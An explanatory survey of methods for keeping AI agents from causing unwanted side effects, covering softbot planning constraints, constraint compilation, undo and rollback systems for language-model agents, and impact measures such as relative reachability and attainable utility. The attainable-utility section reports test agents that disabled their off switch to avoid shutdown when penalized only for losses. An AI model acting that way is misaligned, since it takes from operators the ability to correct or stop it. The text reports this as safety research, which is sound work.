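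The check also depends on the action descriptions being complete. Weld and Etzioni ruled out background rules from which the planner could derive further effects, and required each description to list every fact that the action changes. Suppose someone describes reformatting a tape with the single effect "the tape is blank" and doesn't add that every copy on it is gone. `violation` then finds nothing that matches the backup constraint, so the planner accepts the action no matter how many files it destroys.

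### What "all files" demands of a softbot

The classical assumption that missing facts are false can leave files unprotected if a softbot hasn't looked at them. If the softbot has never listed the directory `/papers`, its planner would treat the files there as nonexistent and their instances of the backup constraint as false at the start. It could then disavow the effects of `rm *`, which deletes the files in a directory without naming them.

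*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information"), a planner from the same group that handles missing information differently. XII extends UCPOP, carries out some steps while it is still planning, and doesn't assume that missing facts are false. It keeps one database of facts and another of local closed-world information, which records where the first database is complete. After running `ls -a` in the directory `/tex`, for example, XII stores the files it found and also records that its list of files there is complete.

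To decide whether a file `foo` is in `/tex`, XII first looks in its database of facts. If it finds nothing there, it checks whether its knowledge of `/tex` is complete. If it is, `foo` is not in the directory. Otherwise, the answer is unknown. XII could not store the negative facts one by one, because infinitely many names are not in `/tex`.

XII can meet a goal about all files in two ways. The softbot may have a command that covers every file at once. Golden and colleagues gave the example of `chmod g+r *`, which they described as making every file in a directory readable by the group. With such a command, XII doesn't need to know which files are there. Otherwise, it first gets complete knowledge of the directory and then handles each file separately. Asked to print everything in `/papers`, it runs `ls -a`, plans to print each file it found, and carries out the plan.

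The `chmod` example also shows how exact the descriptions have to be. In the usual UNIX shells, `*` doesn't match names that begin with a dot, so the command leaves a file such as Gore's `.plan` unchanged. A softbot whose description of the command ignores this would record that every file in the directory is readable when one may not be. The `-a` in `ls -a` matters because plain `ls` also omits these files.

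XII can also lose complete knowledge through its own actions. If it knows the length of every file in `/papers` and then compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length. If it moves a new file into the directory, its list of lengths becomes incomplete. XII treats both as threats, much as UCPOP does with steps that undo a needed condition. It can reorder the steps, or measure the new file before it uses the list. Moving a file out of the directory is not a threat, because XII still knows the lengths of all the files that remain.

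To run `rm *` safely under the backup constraint, a softbot would need this kind of knowledge about both which files are in the directory and which of them are on tape. When the planner doesn't know whether an instance of the constraint was true at the start, the cautious rule is to assume that it was, so the planner can disavow an effect only when it knows the instance was false. Even then, XII assumes that nobody else changes the files in the meantime. If a colleague saves a file in `/papers` after the softbot has run `ls -a`, `rm *` will delete it. Golden and colleagues noted that their softbot attached expiry dates to its beliefs and could recover from errors caused by outdated information, but this doesn't restore a deleted file.

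Golden and colleagues tested XII on UNIX problems, mostly searching for files and moving them, with and without a record of what the softbot knew completely. In a set of 22 problems, 13 of them solvable, the softbot with the record examined 420 plans, executed 55 steps and took 109 seconds of computing time. Without it, the softbot examined 3,707 plans, executed 724 steps and took 966 seconds, and it failed to finish eight problems within 100 seconds each. The gap was smaller on 14 problems that were all solvable, which took 94 seconds with the record and 160 without. Much of the difference came from repeated lookups. In one typical file search, the softbot without the record ran `ls` 16 times more than necessary. The experiments didn't involve safety constraints, but they suggest that keeping the record need not slow the softbot down, and a safety check could use the same record.

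### Turning constraints into preconditions

Weld and Etzioni's planner ran its check while building the plan. TCORE, the 2021 program that removes PDDL3 constraints from a planning problem, does the equivalent work before planning starts. For every action and every `always` constraint, it computes what must be true before the action for the constraint's condition to hold afterward, and adds that to the action's preconditions. An ordinary planner then cannot choose an action that would break the constraint.

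Bonassi and colleagues compute the regression of a condition by replacing each fact f in it with

> (the action makes f true) ∨ (f ∧ ¬(the action makes f false)).

In other words, f is true after the action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action doesn't make it false. For a conditional effect, "the action makes f true" means that the condition for that effect holds. Here are the results for the backup constraint applied to the manuscript, "`paper.tex` is on tape or is a file".

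| Action | "On tape" afterwards if | "Is a file" afterwards if | Precondition to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| `archive paper.tex` | always | it was a file before | none |
| `rm paper.tex` | it was on tape before | never | `paper.tex` is on tape |
| `erase paper.tex` | never | it was a file before | `paper.tex` is a file |
| `compress paper.tex` | it was on tape before | it was a file before | none needed |

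The row for `rm` gives the same requirement the planner found by evasion. The row for `erase` blocks the plan that archives the manuscript, deletes it and then erases the archived copy, because by then `paper.tex` is no longer a file. Compression doesn't change the condition, and TCORE skips such cases.

Regression also produces confrontation. If the constraint is "the paycheck is at home", regression adds a precondition to moving the briefcase from home to the office: the paycheck must be at home and not in the briefcase. Disavowal happens earlier, when someone translates `dont-disturb` into PDDL3 and writes constraints only for the instances that are true at the start.

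Bonassi and colleagues also compared TCORE with five other systems on the same 416 problems. TCORE solved 311, and the next-best two solved 235 and 228. TCORE did best on problems about planetary rovers, where it solved 92 of 94 and no other system solved more than 35. But in a purchasing domain called TPP it solved only 22 of 98, while another system that compiled the constraints through automata solved 58. TCORE has to write out each action for every combination of objects the action could apply to, and it never finished this step for several TPP problems.

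LiftedTCORE, from 2025, avoids writing out the combinations. It computes the regression once for a general action such as "delete ?x" and adds conditions on what ?x may be. Mantenoglou and colleagues proved that a plan solves the rewritten problem exactly when it solves the original one. They also introduced a simpler program, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), which doesn't use regression. It adds the constraint's condition directly to the preconditions of every action. A plan can then enter a forbidden state but can't take another step from it, so a special final action checks the last state.

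This delay does no harm if the planner finishes its plan before acting. But Rodney and XII carried out steps while still planning. An agent like that using LCC could delete the manuscript and only then find that it had no permitted next step, whereas regression would have ruled out the deletion beforehand.

Mantenoglou and colleagues tested the programs on 280 problems from the seven domains of the 2023 planning competition, including Rubik's Cube and a labyrinth. Half of the problems had constraints about named objects, and the other half had constraints with "for all" or "there exists". They gave each rewritten problem to the same planner, LAMA, with a half-hour limit.

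| Program | Constraints on named objects (140) | Constraints with "for all" or "there exists" (140) | Total (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 133 | 113 | 246 |
| TCORE | 132 | 113 | 245 |
| LiftedTCORE | 133 | 105 | 238 |
| LTL-C, an older lifted compiler | 91 | 67 | 158 |

TCORE's rewritten problems had about 21,000 actions on average and took around five seconds to produce, while LiftedTCORE's had 7 and took less than a tenth of a second. The smaller problems and faster rewriting did not lead to more solved problems, partly because LAMA writes out the combinations itself. LTL-C's total includes two domains that it could not process.

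The form of the constraints matters too. On an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, TCORE did best because it changes only the few actions that can affect each constraint. Writing out a `dont-disturb` constraint file by file also produces hundreds of constraints. Using a marker fact and a single "for all" constraint instead gives LiftedTCORE less to add, but it makes the formulas more complicated, and LiftedTCORE's results in the table were worse for constraints of that form.

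### States that lead to a violation later

An action can pass every check and still leave the agent unable to finish without breaking a constraint. Suppose the tape has room for one file and no copy on it may be erased. The softbot uses the room for a short note whose deletion frees hardly any disk space. This breaks no constraint, but if only deleting the manuscript, which can no longer be backed up, would now bring disk use below 90%, the softbot has no safe way to reach the goal. A planner that checks one action at a time will search through everything that could follow the mistake before abandoning it.

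Steinmetz and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 for avoid conditions, which must be false throughout the plan. Their planner searched forward from the initial state and discarded every state in which the avoid condition was true. It also looked for sets of states, which they called traps, from which the goal is out of reach unless the avoid condition becomes true at some point. When the search reached a dead end, the planner identified the facts that caused it and stored them as a description of a trap, so that it could immediately discard other states with the same facts. It could also compute small traps, consisting of combinations of two facts, before the search began.

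They tested this on six competition domains, where they separated out an avoid condition originally written into the action descriptions, and four transport domains, where they forbade certain combinations of roads. On 573 solvable problems, discarding forbidden states alone solved 271, and adding traps of both kinds raised this only to 279. In three of the competition domains, the only states from which a violation was unavoidable were those that already violated the condition, so looking for traps only added time. Putting the avoid condition into every action's preconditions solved just 43, because the standard translation had to expand a large formula separately for each action. LCC uses the same idea and did well in 2025 on other problems, so whether this approach is practical probably depends on the size of the constraints.

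Traps helped much more on problems with no safe plan, where a softbot should refuse the order. Steinmetz and colleagues built 290 such problems. Discarding forbidden states let the planner prove that 83 of them had no solution, and adding traps raised the number to 139. On the remaining 151, the planner reached its limit of half an hour or 4 gigabytes of memory, so a softbot could not tell its user whether a safe plan existed.

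## Cleaning up at the end of a plan

Some conditions matter only once the agent has finished. A softbot has to uncompress a file before it can search it, and nobody minds as long as the file ends up compressed again. Weld and Etzioni wrote `restore` for such cases and called an agent tidy if it respects all its `restore` constraints. The constraint for the compressed files is:

`restore( compressed(f) )`

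In the notation used for `dont-disturb`, with G for the user's goal, a plan of n actions satisfies `restore(C)` if, for every θ,

> if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

`dont-disturb` tests every state from W₁ to Wₙ, whereas `restore` tests only the last one. `restore` also does not apply to changes that the goal requires. If the user asks the softbot to uncompress `letters.txt`, the goal implies that this file should not be compressed, so the constraint exempts it but still covers every other file. Weld and Etzioni ranked the user's order below `dont-disturb` but above `restore`, so a softbot obeys an order even if that leaves a mess.

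The last clause of the definition covers fewer cases than this ranking. Suppose the user wants files left uncompressed, so that `restore` covers "f is not in compressed form", and that on the full disk neither file has a tape copy and there is no tape drive. Under the backup constraint, the softbot can then free space only by compressing something. Weld and Etzioni held that the user's order should take priority over `restore` in a case like this, and their algorithm compresses a file. But the plan violates `restore` by the printed definition, because "disk use below 90%" does not imply that any particular file is compressed.

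### Planning first, tidying second

The algorithm has two phases. In the first, the planner looks for a plan that achieves the goal without breaking any `dont-disturb` constraint, and ignores the `restore` constraints. In the second, it uses the `violation` function to test the effects of the plan's actions against each `restore` constraint. If an effect breaks an instance that was true at the start, the planner adds that instance as a cleanup goal. It then extends the plan to meet the cleanup goals. If it runs out of ways to meet one, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

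Weld and Etzioni's example is a softbot that searches old mail files for a message. Suppose `mail-1992` and `mail-1993` are compressed and `mail-1994` is not. The first phase produces a plan that uncompresses the two older files and runs `grep`, the UNIX search command, on all three. In the second phase, the planner finds that each `uncompress` step breaks an instance that was true at the start, so it adds two cleanup goals and meets them with `compress` steps. Each `compress` step must come after the search of its file, because a causal link keeps the file uncompressed until `grep` has run. The planner leaves `mail-1994` uncompressed because it started that way.

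Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when wiping crumbs off a countertop drops them on a clean floor. The planner therefore runs the same test on every action it adds in the second phase. In this example, the test produces a further cleanup goal for the floor, which the planner can meet by sweeping afterwards or by catching the crumbs as they fall.

### A mess the planner could have avoided

Weld and Etzioni admitted that because the first phase ignores tidiness, it may choose an action whose mess can't be undone when another action would have made none. On the original full disk, where `results.dat` has a tape copy, the first phase could pick either `compress paper.tex` or `rm results.dat`. If it picks compression and the user wants files left uncompressed, uncompressing the manuscript would push disk use above 90% again, so the planner drops the cleanup goal and the manuscript stays compressed.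 Deleting the data would have satisfied the disk-use goal and both constraints.

The planner could find that plan if it reconsidered the first phase after a failed cleanup. Weld and Etzioni avoided this because the planner could end up searching through every way of achieving the goal. They reported that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, and gave two reasons.

One reason was that most actions are reversible. `uncompress` reverses `compress`, and a few steps clean up most messes in a kitchen. This is partly because people have made it so, by writing commands in pairs or installing dishwashers. The other reason was a conjecture that cleanup goals are usually "trivially serializable", meaning that a planner can meet them one after another in any order without undoing earlier progress. The goals for the two mail files clearly qualify. Cleaning the countertop and the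 floor also qualifies, even though wiping the counter last would dirty the floor, because a partial-order planner that has already planned the sweeping can still place the wiping before it.

If both reasons hold, tidying adds work in proportion to the length of the original plan. If a cleanup goal is impossible, however, the planner may keep trying new steps forever instead of dropping the goal. Cleanup goals also can't restore resources that a plan is meant to use up, such as the eggs in an omelet. For these cases, Weld and Etzioni suggested a `min-consume` constraint, under which the agent uses as little of a resource as it can, but they noted that finding the plan that uses the least might require examining every plan.

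### Agents that learn what they can undo

Planners work out the inverse of an action from the action descriptions. Under a definition that *POLAR* (2026) traces to Faber and colleagues, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the state before it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, there may be no action descriptions, so the agent has to discover from experience which actions it can undo.

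Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) side by side. The forward policy learned the task, and the reset policy learned to return to the starting state. While learning to reset, the agent learned to estimate how well a reset would go after any action. In the simplest setting, this estimate is the probability that the reset succeeds. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the agent did not take the action, and the reset policy took over. Because the agent checks before it acts, it avoids the flaw in the two-phase planner, which finds out that a mess is permanent only after choosing the action that makes it.

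The aim was to spare researchers from resetting experiments by hand. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a cheetah runs along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, and that it treats all manual resets as equally bad, whether the robot has broken a wine glass or pushed a block off the table. The reset policy also undoes the task itself, which suits practice runs but not situations where the puck should stay where the robot put it.

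*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates how reversible an action is without learning how to undo it. It defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state in which the agent took it. To approximate this, the method trains a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's history came first. If the agent moves back and forth between two states, the network can do no better than chance, but if one state always precedes the other, the step between them is probably irreversible.

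From these predictions they derived a score for each action and proved that it is at least half the probability that the agent will return under its current policy. A score near zero is good evidence that the agent seldom returns, though it might never have tried. To draw conclusions about every policy, they had to assume that the agent takes each available action with probability at least ρ. An action that can be undone in K steps then scores at least ρᴷ/2. One of their examples, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is a push that takes at least 17 moves to reverse. With ρ at 0.1, its guaranteed score is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment. In practice, the estimates in Sokoban were highly accurate. However, *Learning to Undo*, a 2025 follow-up, argues that comparing only observations close together in time misses longer ways of undoing an action.

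The agent can use the estimate to penalize irreversible steps or to reject them. Grinsztajn and colleagues tried both in a small world where walking on grass permanently spoils it and a stone path also leads to the goal. An ordinary agent walked over the grass, while one with the penalty kept to the path. An agent that rejected irreversible steps spoiled no grass throughout training, although it learned more slowly. However, it had learned which steps to reject from the records of an agent that moved at random and had already spoiled some grass.

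Neither method requires the agent to undo anything. An agent that avoids only irreversible steps could leave a steam roller on the highway and drive home, because that change is reversible.

### Undo for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, the model chooses commands and a surrounding program runs them. The agent can run almost any command, so developers have no complete list of effects from which to derive cleanup goals. Many instead save the state before the agent acts and restore it on request.

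*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves checkpoints of the agent's context (the text the model works from) and the files in its workspace. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores both and adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2% of the time without the system and 87.8% with it. When the researchers turned off only file restoration, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. On a second benchmark, the full system raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. These figures measure how often the agent finished its work, not how much damage it avoided.

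One of their cases resembles the 1994 problem. An agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and leave six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent then made new malformed files. The library correctly rejected them, which would have satisfied a `restore` constraint on "the library rejects f", but their contents differed from the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to the moment before the mistake, recovered the original files and kept its repairs to the library.

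AgentRewind restores only the workspace, so it cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services. Restoring a checkpoint also removes good changes made since then. In one test in *EvoUndo* (2026), a system had to undo one change and keep a valid later one in each of 300 tasks. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Cleanup goals are more selective, because each concerns a single instance of a condition.

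Databases have long used another kind of undo, which pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it. SagaLLM, a 2025 system for language-model agents, adopts this idea but has the model find the compensating action and its inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes this because the model may make them up.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the compensating action from recorded data instead. It restores files and running programs from snapshots. For a remote database, it saves the old contents of the affected rows before each change, then rolls back by restoring them and deleting any rows the agent added. It refuses to run any request that it cannot make reversible. Remote rollback covers only databases so far, and the researchers assume that nobody else is changing the same data. In replays of recorded agent runs, saving a complete snapshot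 each time added 20% to the time for system-administration tasks and 59% for software-configuration tasks. *Planarian* added 1% and about 3% to these, and about 3% to database tasks, so the added time is no longer much of a reason to do without undo.

### Messages, payments and disclosed data

Few agent systems can yet undo their actions, especially actions that affect other people. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse an outside effect such as a payment. An agent can't unsend an e-mail, but it can wait to send it until the rest of the task has succeeded.

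Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, do this for an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. Their system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, but queues the e-mail. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other reservations, possibly for a fee, and discards the e-mail. The researchers ran 500 trials in which a message should not have gone out.

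| Method | Wrongly sent messages, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the e-mail tool labeled as reversible | 300 |

The last row shows that the protection fails when somebody has described a tool wrongly, a weakness the 1994 planner shared. Even when the labels are right, holding messages back has limits. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, such as a transfer and an e-mail, the first may succeed and the second fail. If the agent needs an answer to its e-mail before it can continue, the message has to leave the queue early.

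Atomix does not check whether a message is appropriate. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) add such a check in *Cordon*. They describe an agent that investigates an outage, reads logs containing a secret access key, and drafts a Slack message to colleagues summarizing the logs. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may contain the key. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy, holds outgoing messages, and records which results each message draws on. It checks everything together before releasing anything. In 45 risky test workflows, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while checks modeled on existing defenses stopped 14. Undoing local changes took a median of 4 milliseconds. After releasing a message, Cordon can only keep a record to help with the repair. If the message contained the key, somebody has to replace the key.

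## Measuring change when nobody has listed the conditions

The backup constraint stops a softbot from destroying the manuscript, but not from making it readable to everybody or canceling a colleague's print jobs to free some space. Somebody would have to think of those cases and write constraints for them too. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to do without a list of conditions by having the agent measure how much it has changed the world and reducing its reward in proportion.

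Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every accident. Much of the damage is similar across tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whatever the robot is doing. Amodei and colleagues therefore thought it was worth looking for a general solution. They also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of a room may already reflect what people want.

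One of their suggestions was to penalize "change to the environment", which requires a definition of change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the definition into two parts. At each step, the agent receives

> r(s, a) − β × d(s′, b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the resulting state. The baseline b is the state with which the agent compares s′, and the deviation measure d gives the distance between them. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of change. If walking through a vase saves the agent a few steps, even a small penalty is enough to make it go around. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

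The simplest baseline is the initial state, which works well enough while only the agent changes the world. In such a world, measuring deviation from the baseline is harder than choosing one.

### Counting changed facts

A classical planner already describes the world as a list of facts, so it can count how many of them a plan changes. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, defined this measure for classical planning. With s₀ as the initial state and s as the final one,

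> d(s, s₀) = the number of facts that differ between s and s₀, apart from changes the goal asks for.

On the full disk, compressing the manuscript changes one fact besides disk use, since the file is now compressed. Deleting it also changes one fact, since the file no longer exists. Archiving the manuscript before deleting it changes two facts, so an agent that minimizes the number of changed facts would delete the manuscript without backing it up.

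The count also depends on how the world is represented. If the model lists a file's owner, size and permissions as separate facts, deletion changes all of them and scores worse than compression. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the representation. Klassen and colleagues noted that some facts, such as whether a vase is broken, could carry more weight than others. But then somebody has to decide which facts matter, which the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

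A planner cannot count a change that its model cannot represent. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* explains that this has seldom seemed a problem because people have usually written the model and the goal together for one job, so the model contains little that the job doesn't need. Models learned from data may represent far more facts, which would let a planner detect side effects that its user never considered. The user of such a model may not know which facts are in it, or how small an object must be to count as "small" in the model.

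### Losing the way back

What makes deletion worse than compression is that the agent cannot undo it. Krakovna and colleagues express this through the reachability R(x, y) of state y from state x:

> R(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state two steps away has reachability 0.81. If γ is exactly 1, distance doesn't matter, and R(x, y) is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

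The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, 1 − R(s, b), which rises as the baseline becomes harder to reach. Eysenbach and colleagues used a similar idea in their self-resetting agents. But unreachability cannot exceed 1, and a single irreversible step can raise it to 1, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which takes every state into account:

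> d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

S is the set of all states. For each state x in S, the formula measures how much less reachable x is now than it was from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. It then adds up these losses and divides by |S|, the number of states.

A simple example is a world with a single file, which is intact, compressed or deleted. The agent can compress and uncompress the file, and can delete it from either form, but cannot restore it once deleted. With γ = 1, the reachabilities are as follows.

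| Target state | From intact (baseline) | From compressed | From deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleted | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After compressing the file, the agent can still reach all three states, so the deviation is 0. After deleting it, the agent can reach only one of them, so the deviation is 2/3, even though nobody specified that files matter.

Relative reachability penalizes many deletions more than one, but each further deletion adds much less than the one before. With several such files, deleting k of them leaves only 1/3ᵏ of the states reachable, so the deviation is 1 − 1/3ᵏ. That is 0.67 for one file, 0.89 for two and 0.96 for three. If the task requires the agent to delete one file, the added penalty for deleting ten more is less than half the penalty for the first.

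The result also depends on which commands the agent has. Suppose it can copy a file to tape and back, and tape copies are permanent. There are now six states, because the file may or may not have a copy. Deleting the manuscript without a copy leaves only one of them reachable, for a deviation of 5/6. Archiving it first reduces the deviation to 1/2, so the careful plan now scores better, which it did not when we counted facts. But archiving alone also has a deviation of 1/2, because the agent can no longer reach the three states without a copy, though most people would see no harm in that. If the agent can also erase tape copies, archiving has a deviation of 0.

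This happens because the formula weights every state equally, whether or not anybody cares about it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They also pointed out that reachability accounts for the time needed to return to a state but not for other costs. If the agent could hire a data-recovery firm to restore the manuscript for $5,000, undiscounted relative reachability would register no loss.

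The exact calculation is impractical outside small test worlds because it compares all pairs of states. A disk with twenty files, each in one of three states, has about 3.5 billion states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead.

Amodei and colleagues had considered penalizing another measure of this general kind, empowerment, so that a robot would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can convey to the future state of the world. Roughly, it is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. The group found, however, that empowerment measures the precision of control more than its consequences. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty might also lead an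 agent to break a vase to get rid of the option of breaking it later.

Penalizing a loss of empowerment would discourage that, but it has a different flaw. Krakovna and colleagues noted that an agent could make one state unreachable and another reachable without changing its empowerment. If it destroyed a vase and put something else in its place, the measure might not register the loss. Relative reachability does, because it compares reachability state by state, so a gain for one state can't offset a loss for another.

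### Attainable utility, which also counts gains

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) measured changes in the agent's ability to pursue different goals, rather than changes in states. They assumed that designers will often get a reward function wrong and correct it later, which helps only if the agent can still do what the corrected version rewards. If a robot has already broken expensive factory equipment, correcting its reward function will not undo the damage. Nobody knows in advance what the correction will be, but an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one.

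Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. In the notation used for the other measures, the deviation is

> d(s, b) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|

where n is the number of auxiliary goals and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal i if it started from s. The vertical bars mean that a rise counts as much as a fall.

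Suppose there are two auxiliary goals for the single file, to have it intact for editing and to have it compressed for sending by mail. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step the agent takes to get there.

| Auxiliary goal | Value from intact | Value from compressed | Value from deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the file intact | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Have the file compressed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

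Compressing the file lowers the first value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so the deviation is 0.1. Half of this comes from the agent getting closer to one of its auxiliary goals. A version that counted only losses would give 0.05. Deleting the file gives 0.95 in either version, because both values drop to zero.

Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them, to discourage it from resisting correction. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it disables the off switch. Disabling the switch preserves abilities it would lose by doing nothing, so a measure that counts only losses relative to doing nothing would not penalize it. A measure that counts absolute differences penalizes it heavily, because the change is large. In their tests, the agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and the agent with the full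 penalty did not.

The full version also discourages the agent from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't require. But, as Krakovna and colleagues observed, it can discourage desirable changes more than a penalty on losses would. A softbot that installed a tape drive, for instance, would be penalized for gaining the ability to make backups.

Turner and colleagues' own formula takes the difference between the value of acting and the value of doing nothing for each auxiliary goal, then adds up the differences. It divides the sum by the total value available after doing nothing, so the result doesn't depend on whether rewards run to 1 or to 1,000. With the values in the table, this gives 0.2/1.9, or about 0.11, for compression and exactly 1 for deletion.

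The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble anything a person wants. In small test worlds, Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effects they were testing for. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, since breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase. Five random goals might not protect anything on a disk with thousands of files, where most goals have nothing to do with any one file. For realistic settings, Turner and colleagues suggested giving the agent a small set of goals related to its work, such as handling vases, cleaning, and making products with the factory's equipment, and having it avoid anything that interfered with them. Somebody would have to choose the set, but it could be much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong.

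The method should also take less computation than relative reachability, since the agent learns one value function per auxiliary goal and does not have to compare all pairs of states.

### Tasks that may come later

Two years after proposing relative reachability, Krakovna's group gave a reason why reachability should matter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it.

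Their agent treats its present task as the first of two. The second is unknown, and the agent receives a bonus according to how well it could do it:

> bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σᵢ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to complete task i from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because the researchers interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the task stops at any step. In their experiments, each task was to reach one particular state, and all states were equally likely to be the goal.

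In the single-file world, with γ at 0.9, the sum is 0.93 if the file is intact and 0.33 if it is deleted. The sum is also 0.93 if the file is compressed, because the agent is one step further from the intact state but one step closer to the compressed one. Compression therefore incurs no penalty, and deletion incurs a penalty of 0.6 times the weight.

Rewarding only the ability to return to the starting state is the same as having F give all its probability to one future task, restoring that state, so it has the same flaw as unreachability. With many possible future tasks, an agent that has to break eggs for an omelette still loses reward if it sets the kitchen on fire, because the fire rules out tasks that were still possible after the eggs were broken.

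A second version of the method compares the agent with a hypothetical one that followed a default course, such as doing nothing, and gives credit only for tasks that both could complete. In a world without chance events, the method replaces each Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(b), where b is the state the default course leads to. Krakovna and colleagues showed that this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The single-file world gives these results.

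| Measure | Compress the file | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed facts | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability of the intact state, γ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Attainable utility, two auxiliary goals | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Lost future-task bonus, no default course | 0 | 0.60 |
| Lost future-task bonus, with default course | 0.03 | 0.63 |

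All the measures except the count of facts rank deletion as far worse. They differ mainly in how they treat small, reversible changes, which can still cause trouble because somebody has to reverse them.

*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) addresses this by estimating how much effort future tasks will take. In one example, a robot must move colored blocks to certain regions, one task at a time. To make room for the first block, an ordinary planner puts another block in the blue region, where it gets in the way of the second task and has to be moved again. The anticipatory planner puts that block where it won't interfere, which takes slightly more effort at first but avoids the extra move later.

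All of these measures depend on a forecast of what people will want next. If that forecast is a uniform distribution over states, a task that leaves the manuscript deleted is as likely as one that needs it intact. Krakovna's group suggested learning the distribution from human feedback.

### Other agents' goals and plans

Reachability, attainable utility and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues gave the example of a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf. The robot can easily take it down again, so it has lost no abilities, but shorter people can no longer reach it.

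They therefore defined side effects by what other agents can no longer do. A plan has a goal side effect on another agent if that agent could have achieved some goal in the initial state but cannot achieve it in the state the plan leaves behind. The score of a plan is

> Σ w(G, i) × [agent i can no longer achieve G]

The sum runs over a list of pairs, each made up of a goal G and an agent i. The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and w(G, i) is the weight of the pair. If each weight is the probability that agent i will act next with goal G, the plan with the lowest score is the one least likely to block the next agent. The weights can also express how important it is to keep each option open, whether or not anybody is likely to use it.

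Klassen and colleagues also defined policy side effects, where another agent can no longer reach its goal by the route it intended. Any plan that makes the goal unachievable has this effect too, because it blocks every route. If only the intended route is blocked, the agent may still reach its goal another way, but it has to plan again.

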